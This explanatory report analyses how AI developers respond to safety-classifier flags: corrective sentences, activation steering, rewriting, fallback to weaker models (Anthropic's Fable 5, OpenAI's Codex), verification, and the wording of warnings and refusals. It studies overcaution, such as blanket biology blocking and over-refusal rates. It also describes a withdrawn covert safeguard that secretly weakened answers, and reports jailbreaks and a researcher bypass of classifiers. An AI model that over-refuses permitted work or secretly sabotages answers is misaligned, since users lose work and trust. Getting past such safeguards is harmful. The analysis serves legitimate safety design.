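Safe completion requires retraining the model. Two other methods add a detector to an existing model and intervene while it is writing.

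In *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), a detector repeatedly scores a language model's answer as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system adds a hidden sentence with an apology for nearly writing something unsafe and a promise to be safe. It then repeats the last few words so that the text reads smoothly, and the model continues from there. In one example, a tutorial on stealing credit-card details turned into general information about the dangers of such theft.

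Fonseca and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 260 harmful prompts and a simulated jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety training). They compared it with a self-check, in which the model reviews its finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it seems unsafe. To measure any loss of performance on ordinary tasks, they used 260 from IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

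| | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| Corrective sentence | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| Self-check and refusal | 21.5% | 48.5% |

The corrective sentence prevented about 65% as many unsafe answers as the self-check and did about 40% as much harm to ordinary tasks. The harm fell by a larger proportion than the benefit, which is the condition for lowering the threshold. But the two methods used different detectors, so part of the difference may come from which answers they flagged.

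The corrective sentence also depends on the model already having some safety training. On a version of Llama that someone had altered to answer anything, it reduced unsafe answers only from 98.5% to 93.5%, while the self-check reduced them to 35%.

ALTSTEER, the method of Kwon and colleagues, changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing. Adding another list, called a steering vector, makes some kinds of answer more likely. Kwon and colleagues calculate two of these vectors:

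- The refusal vector is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers.
- The alternative vector is the average for refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safe, minus the average for curt refusals. They then remove whatever part of it points in the same direction as the refusal vector.

For an answer of up to T tokens, the strengths of the two vectors at token i are

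refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

where a and b are the starting strengths. The push towards refusing fades to nothing while the push towards an alternative doubles, so an answer tends to open with a refusal and continue with something useful.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that got a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, the share of alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model now offered alternatives much more often, the harmful ones went from about 2% of all answers to about 13%. Qwen2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives most of the time, did not improve.

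Kwon and colleagues tested a simpler method on Llama, asking the model to rewrite its own curt refusals more helpfully. This method matched or beat steering on all four sets of harmful prompts, but required 1.6 model calls per request instead of one.

Even with a gentler response, Kwon and colleagues chose a less sensitive trigger, with a recall of 76.5% and a precision of 95.9%, over one with 88.8% and 86.6%, because needless steering makes answers to harmless requests worse. Those precision figures come from a test in which about 39% of the inputs were harmful, so the chosen trigger's false-positive rate was about 2%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, as in the running example, the trigger's precision would be between 3% and 4%.

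### Blocking and rewriting compared

None of these experiments keeps the detector and threshold fixed while changing only the response. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) come closest. They gave Qwen2.5 14B, another open model, safety training and then trained it further on 20,000 harmless examples. Such training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and after the further training, the share of harmful requests the model complied with under two standard jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%.

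Guan and colleagues then added a detector that scores each finished answer before the user sees it. They tried three responses to a flag:

- Blocking replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.
- Rewriting asks for a new version from a "safety editor". The instructions are to replace the draft with a short refusal, and a safe alternative where useful, if it helps with something harmful, and otherwise to keep its useful content.
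- Stronger steering pushes the model's activations harder towards safe answers and generates the answer again. They tested this on a version of the model that used steering in place of the original safety training.

The table shows results for the first two at a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe answers. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refused.

| Stage and response | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Safe prompts refused |
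|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training, no detector | 5.8% | 5.2% | 13 |
| Before, blocking | 2.1% | 6.0% | 15 |
| Before, rewriting | 2.1% | 6.0% | 15 |
| After further training, no detector | 50.0% | 10.8% | 27 |
| After, blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% | 31 |
| After, rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% | 30 |

Both responses undid almost all the damage from the further training, and did so equally well. The gentler one scored better on over-refusal by one prompt out of 250, which could easily be chance.

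Guan and colleagues repeated the experiment over a range of thresholds and with smaller models. Blocking consistently reduced harmful compliance. Rewriting worked well on the 14B model but less reliably on the others, perhaps because weaker models are worse at rewriting. Stronger steering had inconsistent effects, and at some thresholds it increased harmful compliance.

This test produced too few false alarms to show whether rewriting is much gentler than blocking. Blocking added only four refusals to the 27 that the model made anyway, so the detector had flagged only about four of the safe prompts that the model had answered. Even perfect rewriting could have avoided only those four refusals. On a smaller model that already refused 101 of the 250 prompts, blocking added no refusals, whichever of three detectors triggered it.

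The difference should grow at lower thresholds, where the detector flags more harmless answers. Guan and colleagues found that on requests without a jailbreak, aggressive intervention could sharply increase over-refusal even when the model already complied with few harmful requests. A company that wants to lower its threshold needs to know how well rewriting works under those conditions.

Rewriting also works as a second check, because the editor's instructions let it treat the flag as a mistake and leave the answer's content unchanged. If the editor handled the same four safe prompts that blocking turned into refusals, it seems to have prevented only one refusal. Four cases are too few to judge the editor, but they show that rewriting can still end in a refusal.

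### Measuring what a harmless user loses

The over-refusal score has a second weakness that more prompts would not fix. Guan and colleagues' grader uses the first 1,000 characters of an answer to classify, yes or no, whether the model refused or significantly avoided helping. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, and the detector flags the answer by mistake. The editor removes the figure but keeps two paragraphs about reading labels and watching for side effects. The grader may well not count this as a refusal, although the nurse has lost the only thing she asked for. Like someone whose post has been demoted, she won't know that anything happened, so she won't complain.

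The other experiments have related gaps. XSTest's grading rules would count the nurse's answer as full compliance. IFEval can detect a spoiled answer, but its score averages that answer with all the answers that no detector flagged. Yuan and colleagues rate helpfulness, but they average it over large groups of prompts and don't isolate answers that a detector flagged by mistake.

A better measure would be the usefulness lost per false alarm. A company could estimate it in four steps:

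1. Collect several hundred requests that the detector flags and that human reviewers judge to be harmless, from real use if possible.
2. For each request, save the answer the model gives with the detector switched off and the answer the user would get under each response.
3. Have graders read every answer in full, without knowing which response produced it, and score how well it does what the user asked.
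4. Subtract each final score from the original one and average the differences.

In symbols, if uᵢ is the score of the original answer to request i and vᵢ the score of the answer the user gets, the loss over n false alarms is

L = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)

Yuan and colleagues' 1-to-4 scale is a good starting point. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4. The invented figures below are for 100 harmless requests whose original answers all scored 4.

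| Response | Refused (1) | Partly answered (3) | Fully answered (4) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Careful editor | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Vague editor | 5 | 85 | 10 | 1.0 |

The vague editor has the lowest over-refusal rate, at 5%, but costs harmless users twice as much as the careful one.

This loss is the immediate harm from a false alarm, h₀ in the earlier formula for H. If later harms are negligible and rewriting prevents as much harm as blocking, as it did on the 14B model, the break-even odds fall in proportion to the loss. With the careful editor, the company could act at a sixth of the odds that blocking requires, and with the vague editor at a third. If rewriting lets more dangerous material through, as ALTSTEER's alternatives did, B is also smaller, and the break-even odds may not fall at all.

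The scale is crude, since a drop from 4 to 3 may be trivial for an essay but serious for an answer about a drug dose. Graders should therefore check accuracy and note what is missing, and the company should look at the worst losses in quality as well as the average. Running computer code is a better test than reading it. Real users may also react differently to a partial answer than graders, who didn't ask the question.

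A company can take all these measurements before launch by running the detector and the editor in the background while users still get the original answers, as long as its existing safeguards stay on. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would show how the loss changes as the detector becomes more sensitive.

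## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A company can pass a flagged request to a less capable model, which is called fallback, instead of refusing the request or rewriting the answer. In June 2026 Anthropic made fallback the usual response to a flag on its most capable public model. This is probably the largest public trial so far of a gentler response in an AI assistant.

### How the fallback works

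On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

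According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the classifiers read the whole conversation and can flag the same message again. They also read files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything about the flagged subject. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message or send it to the weaker model.

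The same flag has a harsher result for software that uses Anthropic's developer API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the API returns a refusal with a reason unless the developer has set up fallback.

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests a "safety margin" and explains that it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic later published what it wants the cybersecurity classifiers to do with four kinds of work. ("Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.)

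| Kind of work | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Flag |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Flag, although security professionals do this daily |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but flag a large fraction |
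| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

### An average of under 5%

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker model and one session in 1,000 was dangerous, at most one in 50 of the sessions that fell back would be dangerous.

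Fallback rates also differ widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, along with 2% of other sessions. The average fallback rate is then only about 4%, but a biologist never gets an answer from Fable to a biology question.

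*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers who found differences of this kind. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported fallback on about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

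### What a flagged user loses

Vals AI tested Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer.

The gap of almost 38 points is between fallback and refusal. Vals AI could not test Fable without its classifiers, so the results don't show how much worse fallback is than an answer from Fable. But no model can score above 100%, so fallback lowered the score by at most 6.8 points, and refusal by at most 44.4. The loss from fallback on this test was therefore at most about 15% of the loss from refusal.

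Science questions with short answers may overstate the weaker model's ability. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. This 5.2-point difference doesn't measure how much fallback lowers performance, since the diverted tasks were mostly about science and may have been harder or easier than the rest. The composite score for both kinds of task was 22.0%, but it would have been 21.0% if 35% of tasks had passed at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one, so the figures probably don't all cover the same set of tasks.

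Anthropic's system card has a more informative comparison, which uses the same tasks with and without the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Mythos 5, which is the same model without the relevant safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier fired and Opus took over for the rest of the task. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the other attempts, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the flagged ones, and the safeguards lowered the success rate on those by about 18 points.

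That is more than three times the overall gap between Mythos and Opus. The flagged tasks may have been the ones where the stronger model had the biggest advantage, or a model may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Some of the difference may also be chance, because 3.7 points is only about 16 successes in 445 attempts. Still, a developer who looked only at the two overall scores would have underestimated how much a flag lowers performance.

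The system card also gives some idea of what people with health and biology questions lost at launch.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 62.7 | 59.3 | 95% |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.0 | 56.9 | 86% |
| BioMysteryBench, "human" set | 83.9 | 80.4 | 96% |
| BioMysteryBench, "hard" set | 46.1 | 40.0 | 87% |

In both pairs, the weaker model scores about 95% as high as the stronger model on the easier test and about 86% as high on the harder test. Someone asking about a blood test probably lost little from the switch, while a doctor or researcher lost more.

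Fallback can also cost the user money. According to Anthropic's help page, if a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, the user pays separately for the blocked request and the answer from Opus. Anthropic charges for the blocked request to make attacking the safeguards more expensive. It does not charge for such early blocks in other categories, where its false-positive rates are higher.

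### When fallback is a mild response

Fallback is mild when the weaker model is almost as useful for harmless work and much less useful for causing harm. To make this precise, let a be the share of the stronger model's usefulness that the weaker one keeps for a harmless user, and b the share of the danger that remains when the user is malicious. If a refusal removes all the usefulness and all the danger, then compared with refusal, fallback does (1 − a) times as much harm and (1 − b) times as much good. Hence

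break-even odds for fallback = (1 − a)/(1 − b) × break-even odds for refusal

The company can use a lower threshold for fallback than for refusal only if a is greater than b. The values below are invented.

| Flagged request | Usefulness kept (a) | Danger remaining (b) | Break-even odds compared with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a blood test | 95% | 20% | 1/16 |
| A long coding task that involves passwords | 80% | 20% | 1/4 |
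| Designing a new drug | 30% | 20% | 7/8 |
| Finding a software flaw that most models can find | 90% | 95% | 2 |

Fallback fails users like the drug designer because the skill that makes the stronger model useful to them also makes it dangerous. A model too weak to help a weapons programme is also too weak to help them, so a notice and an answer from Opus are hardly better than a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Security testers who write exploits have the same problem.

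In the last row, fallback does almost no good, because the weaker model can do the same damage. A similar case arose soon after the launch, when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until 1 July. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and that even much smaller models could write the same exploit.

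Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes the requests to Opus. The company admits that this classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Judged only by the flaws in Amazon's report, the change did some harm and almost no good. It is justified only if someone might have used the same technique to get more serious requests through.

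Fallback also improves on refusal less than the formula suggests if users can easily reach the weaker model themselves. When Fable refuses a question, both harmless users and attackers can paste it into Opus. Automatic fallback then saves the harmless user a minute or two and gives the attacker nothing new. It matters more in automated work, where nobody is there to switch models.

Measuring the benefit requires testing the classifiers and the fallback model together. Anthropic published a graph in which the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, but that test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. The graph therefore shows how well the classifiers detect such tasks. In the real product, how much an attacker can still do depends on Opus and its own safeguards, and according to the system card, Fable and Opus 4.8 perform similarly on these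 tasks.

People also disagree about what to compare fallback with. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that without Fable, everyone would have had Opus, not Mythos. On that view, a flagged biologist is no worse off, apart from some frustration, because they would otherwise have had Opus for every request. This is a good argument for releasing the model with crude classifiers, but it doesn't help in choosing the threshold after release, when each unnecessary flag denies the user an answer Fable could have given.

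Anthropic has since started choosing the weaker model by subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of its apps now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* helps explain the difference. Opus 5 is capable enough at hacking that the riskiest cybersecurity requests it receives fall back to Opus 4.8, but it is much less capable than Fable at long biology research projects. Using the strongest model that is still safe for the subject raises a without raising b much.

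### Retraining the biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had consulted internal and outside experts and rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Fable should now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to the weaker model.

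The 85% is a total across Anthropic's products, and users did not all benefit equally. Claude's apps and Anthropic's own developer platform got the new classifier first, while customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait. Developers who have not set up fallback still get a refusal for each remaining false alarm.

Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for missed cases, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection was lost. If the old classifier flagged 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new one flags 15,000, those totals don't show how many of the 100 are still caught.

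| | Dangerous requests flagged | Precision | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100 | 0.10% | |
| New classifier, if it misses few | 95 | 0.63% | about 17,000 |
| New classifier, if it misses many | 50 | 0.33% | about 1,700 |

Fallbacks drop by 85% and precision rises in both cases. The third row is a good trade only if one missed case does less harm than 1,700 false alarms, and a missed case that helped someone make a biological weapon would do far more harm. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, which suggests that it may have missed few cases, but Anthropic shows the improvement in a diagram without giving a number.

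Progress in cybersecurity has been slower. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1, released in September, than for Fable 5 at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The first version of Fable's system card described one more safeguard, for requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the computing systems that train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It decided to make Fable less effective on these requests without the user knowing, rather than use a visible fallback. Fable would still answer, but the system would alter the user's prompt, steer the model's activations or make small changes to the model itself.

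Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations used Fable as much as the typical customer, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to around 30% of their requests.

Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about AI development now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, as other flagged requests do.

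Anthropic hid the safeguard partly to reduce false positives, according to the company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the classifier has to flag a broader range of requests to resist them. A hidden safeguard gives them no such feedback, so its classifier can target a narrow set of requests and flag few others by mistake. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned users to expect more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

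The argument about probing is sound, but it covers only the number of false alarms, not how much harm each one does. Users who see the notice can reword the request, use a different product or report the mistake, while users who unknowingly get a weakened answer may build on it for days and blame their own code. If hiding the safeguard means a tenth as many false alarms, it reduces the total harm only if each hidden one does less than ten times as much damage as a visible one, which is far from certain. The system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, but does not report this problem for the version that Anthropic released.

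A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* called a refusal "fair enough" but compared the hidden guardrail to "poisoning your code base". Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, drew a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them, and asked why AI research could not have a visible filter too. After the reversal, he wrote that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

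Hidden safeguards also harm people whom they never flag. Anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may wonder whether the system weakened it on purpose. Thezvi illustrates this with a visible safeguard that affects 0.3% of requests and a hidden one that affects 0.03% but makes people worry about 3%. Let h be the harm of a weakened answer and w the harm of worrying about one. The hidden version does less harm only if

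0.03h + 3w < 0.3h

or w < 0.09h. Even if worrying about sabotage is only a tenth as bad as getting a weaker answer, the hidden safeguard does more harm, despite affecting a tenth as many requests. The percentages are guesses, but they show how a very low false-positive rate can fail to settle the matter.

### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had tried something similar four months earlier, in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, though it had no definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that while the company was adjusting its automated monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals.

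*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that sent an entire request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking, when a monitor found signs of suspicious activity. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of a user's requests, including harmless ones, until the user completed verification or the restriction ended. Vaughan reports that ordinary development work often set off the monitors, and that the project's public issue tracker contained dozens of cases.

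Rerouting a whole account can make false alarms more harmful. They are concentrated among certain users, such as people who write security software, who will trigger the monitor repeatedly. If their accounts are rerouted, they lose the stronger model for all their work, including tasks unrelated to security. The harm of a single false alarm therefore has to include its contribution to a possible account-wide restriction.

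Vaughan, writing in April, describes a notice in the product. But in February, a paying customer complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, that Codex had silently moved them to GPT-5.2. They had noticed that Codex was slower and felt different, so they turned on logging and found the older model's name in the logs. Around that time, a bug was causing OpenAI's system to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, though it isn't clear whether this customer was one of them. Without a visible notice, users cannot easily tell a deliberate safeguard from a fault.

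### Letting verified professionals through

Both companies now have programmes for people whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber uses identity checks and other signs of trust, and offers more permissive models by invitation. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. With the release of Fable 5.2, approved security teams can apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 and several other models.

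Verification works mainly by lowering the base rate of dangerous conversations. In the running example, the base rate is one in 1,000, and about 8% of flagged conversations are dangerous. If the base rate among verified users is one in 10,000, the share of their flagged conversations that are dangerous is 0.9%. That is below the 2.4% at which the gentle message in the earlier example breaks even, so the company should ignore a flag on a verified user that it would act on for anyone else.

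This calculation assumes that the checks keep dangerous people out. A stolen account or a dishonest employee could undo much of the advantage, especially since a verified user can use the most dangerous capabilities. Companies therefore have reason to keep some controls after approval. For example, OpenAI requires customers of its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model to register their network addresses before sending any requests, and advises them to have a person approve risky actions.

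Verification also takes time, and some harmless people cannot get it. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, so a student working alone on a toxicology project may have nobody to apply on their behalf. Such a student will keep getting answers from the weaker model, even if they ask the same questions as a verified laboratory.

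## Wording the message

A student whose toxicology question goes to a weaker model sees a notice as well as a weaker answer. The notice's wording can make the student feel accused or merely delayed, and can affect whether they rephrase the question, leave or ask for help. Wording therefore changes the benefit and harm of the intervention, and so how high the detector's score must be to justify using it. It doesn't change the score itself or the chance that the student is dangerous.

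The gentle message in the three-response example had a benefit of 40 and a harm of 1, so it broke even at a precision of 2.4%. Suppose someone rewrites it to sound like an accusation. Harmless users resent it more, which raises the harm to 3, and some people in danger close the window before they reach the helpline number, which lowers the benefit to 30. The message now breaks even at 3/33, or 9.1%. The running example's precision is 8%, so showing the message to everyone the detector flags now does more harm than good.

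### One diagnosis, several names

Omer, Hwang and colleagues (2013) tested how the name of a diagnosis affects treatment choices in *Impact of ductal carcinoma in situ terminology on patient treatment preferences*. They asked 394 healthy women to imagine that they had DCIS, abnormal milk-duct cells that often never become dangerous. They changed the name of the condition but kept the treatments and their outcomes the same. The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences* gives the results.

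| Name | Surgery | Medication | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive breast cancer | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Breast lesion | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Abnormal cells | 31% | 21% | 48% |

If 1,000 real patients reacted like this, calling the condition "abnormal cells" would mean 160 fewer operations. Like a milder treatment, the milder name would reduce both harm and benefit. If 20% of untreated cases become invasive within ten years, the low end of the range given earlier, about 128 of the 160 women would avoid an operation they did not need. The other 32 would go without one that might have prevented a cancer, though monitoring should catch some of those cancers early.

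Experiments that use imaginary choices can exaggerate the effect of a name. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) describes a study in which 550 Australian adults made imaginary treatment choices for the same thyroid condition under three names. Across all their choices, 19.6% wanted their whole thyroid removed when the name included "cancer", compared with 10.5% when it was "papillary lesion". A second analysis counted only the first name each person saw and included less extensive surgery. In that analysis, 32.3% chose surgery under the "cancer" name and 24.1% under "papillary lesion", a difference that could be due to chance. People who see several names in a row may notice and react to the contrast, which real patients don't see.

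Better information can work as well as a softer name. In *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) asked 1,340 Australian men to imagine having a low-risk prostate finding, and 1,435 women to imagine that their partner had one. Some participants read only a description of the treatments, while others also saw the chances of side effects and of the disease spreading under each option. The table shows the share of women who preferred surgery or radiotherapy.

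| Name | Description only | With the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Low-risk prostate neoplasm | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Low-risk prostate lesion | 15.8% | 18.5% |

The word "lesion" had a large effect on women who had little other information, but no detectable effect on women who had the numbers. Among men, changing only the name or only the information had small and uncertain effects. Combining "neoplasm" with the numbers had the clearest effect in both groups, lowering the preference for surgery or radiotherapy by 9.2 percentage points in men and 12.6 in women.

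A vague name can also hide what people need to know. *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication* reports on a panel of women and health professionals who considered 14 names for DCIS and could not agree on one to recommend. One woman in the paper objected that "abnormal cells" could give patients "a false sense of security". A company would create the same problem if it softened a warning about a hacked account until it read like a routine update.

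### Warning about one item or about everything

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 experiment comparing specific and general warnings about news headlines. About 2,500 Americans saw six false headlines and three true ones. Some participants saw a tag under four of the false headlines, reading either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking sites. Some first saw a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one Facebook had used.

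Participants who saw no warning rated false headlines at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. This fell to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag. The tags had no measurable effect on belief in true headlines. A general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and in true ones by 0.12, so it made people slightly more suspicious of all headlines without helping them tell true from false.

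The two kinds of warning may work better together. The regression results imply that the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines among people who also saw "Rated false" tags. The tags may have shown readers which headlines to doubt.

The stronger tag, "Rated false", worked better, but Clayton and colleagues tagged only false headlines, so their experiment does not show what either tag would do to a true story. If "Rated false" also does more harm when it is wrong, the break-even probability may hardly change, because the benefit and the harm are both larger. Blunt wording would then be no reason to raise or lower the threshold, though a platform should not write "Rated false" on a story nobody has checked.

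If an AI company permanently displays a general warning about dangerous medical answers, it could make people distrust good advice, whereas a note beside one doubtful dose applies only to that dose.

### An offer that people can ignore

A message can also let readers decide whether it applies to them. Suppose the company offers a chat with a counsellor "if you are thinking about suicide" in every flagged conversation. In the running example, 900 people in danger and 9,990 harmless users see the offer. If 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second accept, the counsellors hear from 180 people in danger and about 50 who are not. Precision is then 180/230, or about 78%, among the people who accept, compared with 8% among everyone who sees the offer.

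When a reader accepts the offer, the odds of danger rise by a factor of 40 (20/0.5), from about 1:11 to more than 3:1. The readers act as a second detector, and they know something the first could only estimate.

The drawback is that 720 of the 900 flagged people in danger do nothing. The detector missed another 100, so only 18% of the people in danger reach a counsellor. The 720 may also include those in the most danger, if despair makes people less likely to accept help. A company should therefore never assume that someone who doesn't respond is safe.

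Both uptake rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the smaller one.

| Uptake, real cases | Uptake, harmless users | Real cases who act | Harmless users who act | Precision among those who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 5% | 180 | 500 | 26% |

Alarming language could easily move a message from the first row towards the third, because it may persuade harmless people that something is wrong with them.

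To see what the offer does to the threshold, suppose the chat is worth 100 to someone in danger and costs a harmless user 20 in time and worry, while reading the line costs a harmless user 0.5. Averaged over everyone who sees the offer,

B = 0.20 × 100 = 20

H = 0.5 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.6

so the offer breaks even at 2.9%. Connecting every flagged user to a counsellor automatically would have a benefit of 100 and a harm of 20.5, and would break even at 17%. It would also give the counsellors 10,890 chats to handle instead of 230.

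The offer still does not justify the lower threshold from the earlier example, because only 0.25% of the extra flags are real, far below 2.9%. Moving to that threshold would bring in ten more people in danger and about 100 more who are not, and some 20,000 others would read a line that does not apply to them.

Self-sorting works only if readers can tell whether the message applies to them and want what it offers. People usually know whether they are thinking about suicide, but a woman with DCIS can't tell whether it will become invasive. Someone planning a cyberattack won't press a button to admit it, so the offer provides no protection against people who want to get past the detector.

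### How refusals feel to users

When a company has to withhold something, the wording matters more because the user has lost an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that Wester and colleagues (2024) found users often considered brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than responses that gave information or redirected them. The 2024 study did not vary what users wanted the answer for.

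*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the wording and the motive, pairing each neutral question with a harmless and a malicious motive. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Each of the 480 American participants asked eight questions, four with each motive, and rated the answers on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 ratings.

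The answers came in five types:

- A bare refusal declined without a reason.
- An explained refusal gave a reason.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- A partial answer gave general information and left out anything specific enough to act on.
- A full answer gave everything the participant had asked for.

Half the participants got full answers to their harmless questions and some form of refusal to their malicious ones, and the other half got the reverse. The table shows how far each type of response fell short of a full answer. The last column covers only questions with a harmless motive, where a refusal corresponds to a false alarm. Its values come from adding coefficients in the paper's more detailed regression.

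| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Perceived transparency | Satisfaction, harmless motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.5 | +2.9 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| Explained refusal | −2.7 | +2.3 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| Redirection | −2.7 | +2.3 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Partial answer | −1.4 | +1.1 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Compared with a bare refusal, the partial answer more than halved the loss of satisfaction and the added frustration. Among participants with a harmless motive, it lowered satisfaction about 40% as much as a bare refusal did. If satisfaction were a fair measure of harm, and the partial answer prevented as much misuse, a company could justify using it at about 40% of the odds of danger needed to justify a bare refusal.

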